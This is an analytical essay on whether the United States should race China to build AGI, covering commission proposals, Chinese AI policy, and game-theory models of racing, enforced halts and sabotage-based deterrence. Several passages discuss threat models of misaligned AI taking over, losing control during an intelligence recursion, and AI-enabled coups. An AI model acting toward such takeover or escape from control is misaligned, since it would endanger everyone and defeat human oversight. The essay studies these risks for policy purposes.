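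Kuiken's second argument was more careful than Helberg's. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on intelligence agencies to warn them. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made this look prescient. The argument seems to me a sound reason to watch China closely or have a plan ready, whatever one makes of the evidence. But it is a weak reason to start a race, because a government can always imagine being surprised and would never find a good moment to stop.

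### Was China racing in 2024?

Helberg also made a claim of fact. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters on the day the report came out.

The commission's chapter on emerging technologies has plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead in AI. In May 2017 a Google program beat China's best player of the board game Go, a defeat that Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". Two months later China's State Council adopted a plan to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into the rest of the economy. The commission cites an estimate that the state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014. It also describes a national network of data centres that would move computing to western provinces with cheap power, and military uses of AI such as autonomous vehicles and faster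 decision-making.

None of this is specific to AGI, and much of the chapter describes China as behind the United States. The commission found that the United States led in most of what AI requires, including chips, computing power and models. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Engineers interviewed by the New York Times thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years. Chinese censors required companies to submit thousands of questions that their chatbots would refuse to answer, and the commission thought this might hold the models back.

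Lovely criticized the report on the day of its release. He found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it, and concluded that the report offered no evidence for Helberg's claim. He noted that the 2017 plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030, which he converted to about $190 billion. One market forecast was already about $155 billion. The target looks like ambitious industrial policy, and a government that expected machines to outthink all humans by 2030 would presumably aim higher. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

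He also listed technical mistakes. The commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and writes that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". These errors suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the chapter before all 12 commissioners signed it. They aren't evidence of whether China was racing, and the commission could still be right about the importance of AGI.

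I think Lovely's main criticism stands, with some limits. A plan published in 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later, and he did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. The commissioners also received classified briefings and could put some findings in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence they couldn't publish. But Kuiken's advice not to wait for the intelligence agencies would be odd if those agencies had already told him that China was racing. More likely, the commissioners inferred a race for AGI from a general race for technology.

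### Chinese policy and spending since then

Some of the best evidence against Helberg's claim comes from the commission's own staff. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission, Luong (2026) points out that the Chinese phrase English writers often translate as "artificial general intelligence" means something closer to "general AI", a system with broad abilities. Chinese planners use it for goals such as higher factory productivity, without implying a comparison to human intelligence, so a sentence in a policy document that sounds alarming in translation may be quite ordinary in the original.

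Luong describes a Chinese strategy built on wide adoption. In August 2025 the State Council made the AI+ Initiative the organizing principle of its AI policy, with targets for using AI in science, industry and public services. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge far less than American companies for access. Factories and robots that use the models then produce data for improving them. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, was blunter, telling a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (Chan, 2026).

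The spending figures fit this account. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America had put the Chinese total as high as $98 billion, but even then the four American companies would have spent more than three times as much. The largest publicly known American training run that year, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computation as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (5 × 10²⁶ operations against 1.5 × 10²⁵).

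So far, China has let its companies publish the weights of their best models, which is also hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive strategic advantage. A government that expected the first AGI to dominate the world would want to keep its best models secret, as Aschenbrenner wants for American models.

There is real evidence on the other side, mostly about companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was its main objective, and that September he called superintelligence its final objective. These are large, well-connected companies, and the party can direct private business when it wants to. Beijing also guards its AI talent. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United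 States.

State support is substantial too. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that the free release of Chinese models is a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries depend on them. If true, that is a serious competitive threat, but the contest is for customers. The same investigators concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A country in that position is following closely rather than about to break away.

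Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or is simply short of chips. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission's 2026 report attributes most of the remaining gap in computing power to American export controls. The report also describes the Chinese military seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Chinese companies renting time on such chips in Malaysian data centres. If scarcity explains the strategy, China could change it within a year or two of getting the chips.

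I think the Chinese state wants to lead in AI but has not made AGI its organizing goal, though several Chinese companies have. If Beijing were racing in the commission's sense, it would probably pool scarce chips in one or two laboratories, stop the release of model weights and move senior researchers into closed sites. The commission is badly placed to find out whether Beijing is racing. Kuiken led its first visit to China in seven years in July 2026 and complained of a cool reception. According to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), the analyst Denis Simon thought Beijing saw little to gain and some risk in letting technology executives speak candidly to the commissioners.

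### What became of the recommendation

Congress does not appear to have taken up the commission's proposal. The closest it came was a provision in the annual defence act of December 2025, which told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study the future of advanced AI, including systems that might lead to AGI. The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require the government to report on China's advanced AI capabilities within 180 days and then every year for three years.

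The commission's attention also shifted. None of the hearings listed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) had AI in its title, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with quantum computing. Commissioners still linked AI with quantum computing, arguing that whoever led in them would control the encryption of the digital economy. In June 2026 the commission published a glossary of AI terms for Congress, announced in its *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026). Such a glossary might have helped it avoid some of Lovely's criticisms two years earlier.

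By then Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair. In August 2026 Kuiken told Reuters that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy. The commission had found that American companies had nearly used up the open internet as training data, while China was systematically collecting data from its factories and businesses. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published that November, has one chapter on data and another on China's effort to control every layer of AI technology from chips to models. None of the ten chapter titles includes AGI. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report made 30 recommendations and concentrated on AI, chips and data security. The commission's view of the contest had moved much closer to Luong's, in which the country that uses AI most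 widely gains the advantage.

### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to a Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and puts it under the Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime project's laboratories. The department is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data on one platform, train AI models on that data, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and help run experiments. The order gave it 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem.

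The Genesis Mission, which reporters and officials compared to the Manhattan Project, only slightly resembles the commission's proposal. It aims to speed up discoveries in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials, and AGI is not among its goals. It has no DX rating, and the order depends on money that Congress provides separately. In December 2025 the department announced about $320 million of investment, less than a thousandth of what the four American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure that year.

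Both plans do use private companies. The department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Genesis Mission also relies on automated research, as an intelligence explosion would, but mainly in physics, chemistry and biology rather than in AI itself. A future administration could turn the platform towards AI research, but it would control far less computing power than the companies already have.

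### What the administration means by winning

The Trump administration describes AI as a race. An executive order in January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the following month Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Helberg joined the administration that year as an under secretary of state, and his idea about permits became policy when Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for large data centres.

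That plan's goal differs from the commission's, however. The White House wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It wanted other countries to buy American chips, models and software, a contest for market share that looks rather like the strategy Luong attributes to China. The plan also included federal research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so it went further on loss of control than the commission's recommendation.

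What the United States is racing to win matters most for its policy on chips. Someone who believes the first AGI will settle the balance of power should want to deny China every advanced chip, because China is short of them, while someone who wants the world to run on American technology has a reason to sell them. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved customers in China. By November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those complaining that the Commerce Department had done too little to stop advanced chips reaching China illegally, and the department issued a rule meant to end the renting of Nvidia chips through third countries. Two months earlier, the administration had agreed to a dialogue on AI with Beijing.

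## The argument that racing defeats itself

Aschenbrenner and the commission both argue that the United States should hurry because the first country to build AGI will dominate the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this but argue that it makes hurrying a mistake. They grant supporters of racing two premises. The first is that superintelligence gives whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, which must include a way around nuclear retaliation. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman defend neither premise, because they only want to know what else follows from them.

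People who favor racing can't answer this argument by saying that superintelligence would spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, because rivals could then keep up and the reason for racing would disappear too. But the argument doesn't apply to people who want to lead in AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

### War, loss of control and power at home

If an American superintelligence could disarm China, a Chinese government that put survival first would have to treat the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres or chip factories before the Americans finished. All-out nuclear war would be as bad for China as losing the race, but Beijing might expect that a cyberattack or a few conventional missiles would not escalate that far.

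Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has no rival to race against. The United States might hide the project, but its power use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because if China can't keep up by stealing the work, it has more reason to attack.

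The list omits one case. A country could reasonably want a head start on a rival that does not yet take AGI seriously, which is how Aschenbrenner saw China in 2024. But a trillion-dollar American project would probably lead China to do so.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but are less sure that it would bring a preventive war. Officials who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and China and the United States seem unlikely to attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But Washington risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. Rendall and his colleagues also worry about war by mistake. Nobody can measure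 AI capability the way they can count missiles in satellite images, so each side in a crisis could believe it was ahead.

These doubts support the case for racing less than they seem to, because a Chinese government too sceptical to attack would probably also be too sceptical to race.

The argument about loss of control depends on how fast AI improves. If it improved gradually, rivals would copy each step or interfere, and nobody would get far enough ahead to dominate. A decisive advantage is therefore most likely to come from a sudden leap, for instance when AI systems take over AI research. People are also most likely to lose control during a leap, because methods that restrained one system may fail on a far more capable successor, and researchers would have little time to invent better ones. Losing control would do more harm too, since a system that could defeat every foreign army could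 also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman argue that the racer's premise, that AI can give a decisive advantage, makes loss of control both more likely and worse, but they take no position on how likely it is.

Aschenbrenner's answer is the healthy lead, which helps only if a country that had just raced for it would then spend it on safety.

The third danger is domestic. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the army that they had over foreign states. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. A race makes this harder to prevent because it rewards speed and secrecy, which leave legislators and voters little chance to design checks. A supporter of racing can reply that they would still rather take this chance with Washington than with Beijing. That is a fair comparison,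 but anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that an American victory would secure democracy.

### The racer's game

None of this proves that the United States should hold back while China goes ahead, and Katzke and Futerman give an example in which it shouldn't. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence, and so a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that threatens everyone. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If Washington rates loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, it will build, because a 10 per cent risk is smaller than a 20 per cent risk.

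The answer would change if American restraint, perhaps together with a treaty, cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent. So the case for racing depends on how much one side's choice affects the other's. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) studies this with a series of simple games.

They begin with the game as they think racers see it. Two countries each decide whether to race. If neither does, each gets 3 points. If only one does, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0, because the winner can dominate the loser. If both race, each gets 2. Only the order of the points matters.

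Suppose you are one of the countries. Racing gives you 4 instead of 3 if your rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if your rival races, so racing is better whatever your rival does. Your rival reasons the same way, and you both end up with 2 when you could have had 3 by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side would do better by breaking it.

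Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the payoffs in three steps:

| Payoffs to one country | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race | When racing is the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racer's view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Always |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Always |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | If there is any chance that the rival races |
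| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | If that chance is above two-thirds |

For the first step they list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned system could take over, or someone could use an obedient one to seize power. A country that feared losing could start a war. A run of smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until humans no longer controlled anything important. Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first risk.

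Advocates of racing often argue that slowing down would also slow safety research, which needs more capable systems both as subjects and as research tools. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this but reply that better models can't speed up everything. For example, a treaty that keeps the loser of a race from going to war takes time to negotiate, however capable the models are. They also borrow the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between the level of capability a developer can handle safely and the level it has built. Tests can show when a developer is about to exceed the level it can handle safely, but that helps only if it can stop, and a country committed to racing has mostly given up that option.

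This is a good argument against relying on safety research during a race, but it doesn't change the best move. If the payoff for mutual racing drops from 2 to 1, the dilemma gets worse, yet racing still beats holding back whatever the rival does. A government can therefore believe that a race would be terrible and still think it has to take part.

The second step is that a country that races alone may not come to dominate. It may need to be many steps ahead, and it may never get there if its rivals can steal its models, copy its methods or sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, because racing and holding back now have the same payoff against a rival that holds back. But racing still never does worse, and it does better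 if there is any chance that the rival will race, so a cautious government would race.

Only the third step changes the type of game. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that countries that cooperate could share safety techniques, agree on tests, prevent misuse and reduce the risk of war. A country now gets 5 for holding back and 3 for racing if its rival holds back, but it still gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back if its rival races. The two stable outcomes are that both race or that neither does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

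The better choice now depends on the probability *p* that a government assigns to its rival racing. Holding back gives an average payoff of 5(1 − *p*), and racing gives 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*, so racing is better only if *p* is above 2/3. A government with no idea what its rival will do would set *p* at 1/2, and would get 2.5 on average from holding back and 2 from racing.

That apparently encouraging result depends on the 5. If mutual restraint is worth 5 and the other payoffs are the same as in the racer's game, there are still two stable outcomes, but racing becomes the better reply once *p* passes 1/3. Katzke and Futerman also describe a trust dilemma, with 10 points for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back against a racer. (Their table fits their text only if the column player's number comes first.) With those numbers, racing becomes the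 better reply only once *p* passes 8/9. The payoffs have the same order in all three games, but the threshold ranges from 1/3 to 8/9. A government can infer from the order that a threshold exists, but nobody has measured where it lies.

Aschenbrenner and his critics mainly disagree about whether a country is better off dominating its rival or sharing the future with it. Aschenbrenner fears a permanent dictatorship, and would presumably prefer American victory to any arrangement that leaves the Chinese Communist Party an equal partner. If so, he would still face a prisoner's dilemma even if he agreed with everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the risks.

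### When teams know how close they are

These games allow only two choices, to race or not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a much older model in which competitors choose how many safety precautions to drop. The three wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, years before American politicians talked of an AI race with China.

In the model, each team gets a random level of skill between 0 and some maximum, then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest builds the first AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 point for its own success and 0 for a disaster. Its payoff for a rival's success depends on how hostile the teams are. At full hostility the payoff is 0, so a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

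Suppose two fully hostile teams each have a skill level between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own level or the other's. Each then expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, and winning is worth the safety level that remains. But the cut also adds that much risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

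Now suppose that both teams know both skill levels. The weaker team can still win if it drops enough safety, and the stronger team has to prevent that. At full hostility, the stronger team can keep its safety level no higher than its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead, it picks a safety level of 0.3. Its rival would then have to drop every precaution just to tie, which isn't worth it. The average gap between two random skill levels is one third, so the chance of disaster rises to two thirds.

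Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The danger comes from teams that know they are close behind the leader. But more information doesn't always increase the risk. If the teams are half as hostile, the chance of disaster is about 56 per cent when each knows only its own skill and about 42 per cent when all teams know each other's skill. With no information it would be zero, because precautions would then be worth more than winning.

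The result supports Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead, because a leader's safety grows with its lead when both sides are fully informed. It also counts against any plan that relies on both sides following the race closely. A laggard can see from public rankings of AI models how little safety it would have to cut to catch up, and the measured American lead of about seven months is the sort of gap that would tempt it to do so.

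The model doesn't justify secrecy between governments, because its teams can't make agreements. It therefore leaves out the most useful thing a rival could learn, which is that the other side has kept its word. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust. They also found that less hostility always reduces the risk and that more teams usually increase it. With five fully hostile teams that know nothing, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent instead of 50.

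### "The rival may race anyway"

An obvious objection is that restraint is worthless if the rival races anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, and they think no government is ever certain of this. Racing gives the rival a reason to race, and a country that holds back can still use treaties, sanctions or deterrence to influence what the rival does. They add that China did not appear to be racing when they wrote, which fits the evidence on Chinese policy and spending since 2024.

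That answer works better for governments than for companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba were pursuing AGI anyway. If a government does nothing, its companies will carry on. The two governments can therefore get the 5 points for mutual restraint only if they both actively hold their companies back, which requires far more than deciding not to launch a Manhattan Project.

A further problem arises when the two countries aren't equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, changes the older model so that losing control can be much worse than losing the race. Two states choose whether to race or to pause until they can build superintelligence safely. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, victory is worth 1 and defeat 0. A catastrophe is worth less than 0, but the paper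 doesn't specify how much less.

If two equal states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. Their formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe is about 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Below that ratio, both states race. Above about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races. The range between these thresholds is the trust dilemma, in which each state should pause only if its rival does. Both thresholds fall if losing the race is less damaging, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence can be built.

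Human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as coming second in the race, so a government that put the risk of extinction at 15 per cent ought to pause unconditionally. Governments are not pausing, and the simplest explanation is that they don't believe the 15 per cent estimate.

The model is less reassuring when one side starts ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, and the gap between defeat and catastrophe is twice the gap between victory and defeat. The leader then does better to pause whether or not the laggard races. The laggard does better to race, because that raises its chance of winning from about 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion, and it resembles what critics of a pause fear from China. They quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, which argued that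 a unilateral ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In their model, pausing can help the laggard in this way even when it is the leader's best choice. A treaty would therefore have to offer the laggard something it couldn't get by racing.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome than they once did, which would make a pause more stable. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety but don't mention that Trump revoked it in January 2025. Opinion among researchers and the public has moved further than policy.

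These papers are less independent of one another than they look. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the papers by Rendall's and Roussel's groups. Two of Roussel's other co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

### "Nobody can check"

Supporters of racing also object that a country could never know whether its rival was keeping an agreement. If racing were a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would not hold without that knowledge, because each side would cheat whenever it could. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat unless it expects the other to, so inspection can be imperfect. With the final payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*, holding back is the better choice for a government that is only a little more than one-third confident that its rival is doing the same.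 In practice, a government would probably demand much more confidence, since a mistake could be irreversible.

To explain why arms-control treaties are nevertheless rare, Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that inspections often have to reveal so much that they endanger the inspected country. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that treaties are easiest when inspectors can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and when the technology isn't integrated into the wider economy and the armed forces. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so no economy depends on it.

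This is the weakest step in Katzke and Futerman's argument. Companies train their most capable models in the same data centres, and often for the same purposes, as the products they sell, so finding the data centres wouldn't be enough. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that the task would get harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use far fewer chips.

### An enforced halt

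Some people conclude from these premises that countries should stop and make sure that everyone else stops too. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written the most detailed proposal. They start from the view that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction, and that nobody is on course to prevent this. If only the United States paused, they expect a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

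Under the draft agreement, the two countries would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the 10²⁴ limit, and Grok 4 about 500 times. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would explicitly allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

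A limit on computation alone isn't enough. Scher and colleagues, like Aschenbrenner, estimate that better algorithms bring about a threefold gain each year, so a training run at the legal limit could match Grok 4's in less than six years. They would also ban research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

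To verify the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and monitor their use. Governments would combine sales records, intelligence, data on electricity use and surprise inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves. Research would be harder to monitor, and governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. By the proposal's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

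Enforcement would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. After that, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. The halt might last for decades, until alignment researchers had a long record of solving problems and governments had dealt with misuse, unemployment and concentrated power.

The authors acknowledge that under an agreement the United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose some of the benefits of better AI, and inspections might expose secrets. They also accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and chips, but answer that without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever built. Their reply is plausible if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the monitoring would be the larger danger.

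Another objection is that a shorter pause might be enough, because AI systems could do much of the alignment research. Aschenbrenner expects something like this. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the hard problems, and that systems capable enough may already be dangerous. Nobody has good evidence about whether AI systems will be able to solve these problems before they become dangerous.

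Aschenbrenner's main objection to any treaty is the risk of breakout. The draft leaves existing chips in use, which Scher and colleagues admit could let a country restart quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the delay to a decade or more, but they judged this too costly. They are optimistic that good inspections and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

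They also write that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make leaders act. That doesn't follow because, as Katzke and Futerman's example showed, a government can accept a 10 per cent risk from its own project if it sees a greater one in its rival's. It would be persuaded by evidence that a halt would bind its rival, so the case for the draft depends more on its inspections and enforcement than on its estimate of the danger.

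The most contentious part is how far enforcement should go. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, called in *TIME* for an international moratorium and said that governments should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium. He wanted them to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", in a passage quoted by Katzke and Futerman, even in a country that had not signed.

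Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need to be backed by a threat of attack. They argue that once leaders understood the danger, none would want to build a superintelligence unless they thought someone else was building one, and the prospect of war would deter any who still wanted to. But that prospect deters only if leaders believe someone might attack, so the argument still depends on the threat.

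Yudkowsky's reasoning is consistent if a single violation could kill everyone, since a limited war would then be the smaller loss. A government that put the risk at 1 per cent might regard the airstrike as the catastrophe. A coalition could plausibly threaten a small country that had one illegal data centre, but force is least useful against China and the United States, which own most of the chips and could both answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons.

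## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by threat of sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of a Chinese attack as a reason for the United States not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the same danger but want governments to use it as a deterrent. If every great power expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, perhaps none will try. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive in chips and industry.

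### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues first dismiss three rival approaches, starting with a hands-off strategy they nickname "YOLO". Its supporters oppose all restrictions on AI developers, chips and models, including mandatory testing and export controls, and want American companies to keep publishing model weights. They argue that AI helps defenders more than attackers, so spreading it widely is safe.

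*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that defenders are at a disadvantage against the two kinds of attack it treats as most dangerous. An engineered virus copies itself and can spread long before anyone has a cure. Power and water systems may run outdated software for years, because operators can't interrupt service to install a fix or the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. Defenders have to find every hole, because an attacker needs only one. The paper also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming Soviet missiles, which never came close to an impenetrable shield. It also calls the hands-off strategy incoherent, presumably because its supporters want to beat China but would sell it the chips.

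Under a voluntary moratorium, developers would stop work either now or once tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as hacking. But armed forces want AI that can hack, so a test result meant to trigger a pause would make them more interested. Without inspections, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it.

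That is a good reason to reject a voluntary halt, but not the enforced halt that Scher and colleagues propose, which includes inspections and penalties. The two camps are closer than the word "moratorium" suggests, because an enforced halt and MAIM both work only if outsiders can spot dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), like Scher and colleagues' proposal, comes from MIRI, and it opens with Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on rogue data centres before it turns to MAIM.

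Under the monopoly strategy, a single project would build superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. A milder version would give the work to an international consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this version to the Baruch Plan and discusses it only briefly because policymakers have shown less interest in it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* directs most of its criticism at an American Manhattan Project, a proposal it attributes to the congressional commission. It describes a desert compound, staffed by top researchers and supplied with chips under the Defense Production Act, whose stated goal is a strategic monopoly. The commission's proposal was much vaguer. It called for contracts with companies and a priority rating under the same act, but mentioned neither a compound nor a monopoly. The desert project looks more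 like the secure site in Aschenbrenner's plan.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that China would see the desert compound by satellite and know what it was for. China could also see the data centres of companies working under government contracts, but those would look much like the ones American companies are building anyway. A project of the kind the commission proposed would therefore be as easy to attack as the desert compound, but harder to recognise as a bid for dominance.

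### How an American project could end

Hendrycks and colleagues draw a diagram of what could happen if the United States started a superintelligence project. It begins with China choosing whether to sabotage the project. If China does, the confrontation between the two nuclear powers escalates. If China holds off, either country may pull ahead and start an intelligence recursion.

If the leader loses control of the recursion, the diagram ends in "omnicide", the death of everyone. If the leader keeps control and the recursion produces a superweapon, the leader crushes its rival. If the United States keeps control but gets no superweapon, the balance of power hardly changes. But China has seen the United States try for a monopoly and condemns the attempt, so this path leads to escalation too.

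For the United States to win, China must hold off, the American project must stay ahead, its developers must keep control, and the recursion must produce a weapon that can overcome China's nuclear forces. If each of these had an independent 80 per cent chance, all four would happen about 41 per cent of the time. Those numbers are illustrative, because *Superintelligence Strategy* gives no probabilities for the branches. It calls extreme escalation the typical outcome, but the diagram can't establish that, because a single branch could be much likelier than all the others.

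The diagram also has no branch for the outcome Aschenbrenner hopes for, in which China sees that it is losing and accepts a deal. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would sabotage the American project long before then. The diagram shows only what happens if the United States goes ahead, but a president would also want to know what happens if the United States holds back and China starts its own project. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the United States would then sabotage China's project, so neither country would reach superintelligence.

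### Why a rival would interfere

*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly argues that rivals have a reason to stop a state from building superintelligence first, whether that state would keep control of it or lose control. If the state keeps control, it can dominate or destroy its rivals, and they have only its word that it won't. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, gives the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. If the state loses control, its rivals are in as much danger as it is.

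The argument's main strength is that it doesn't depend on any view about alignment. A Chinese official who expects American researchers to solve alignment should fear American domination, and one who expects them to fail should fear an AI that no one controls. Only someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, or would not be very powerful, can ignore both dangers. Hendrycks made this point in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said that anyone who thinks superintelligence would not change the balance of power is betting that no destabilizing inventions remain to be found, such as sensors that can track submarines across whole oceans.

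The threat of sabotage also works only if rivals can carry it out, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that large AI projects are easy to disrupt. Training the most capable models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and a powerful state could block the supply chain for that hardware for months or years. Hendrycks, like Katzke and Futerman, doubts that anyone could hide such a project.

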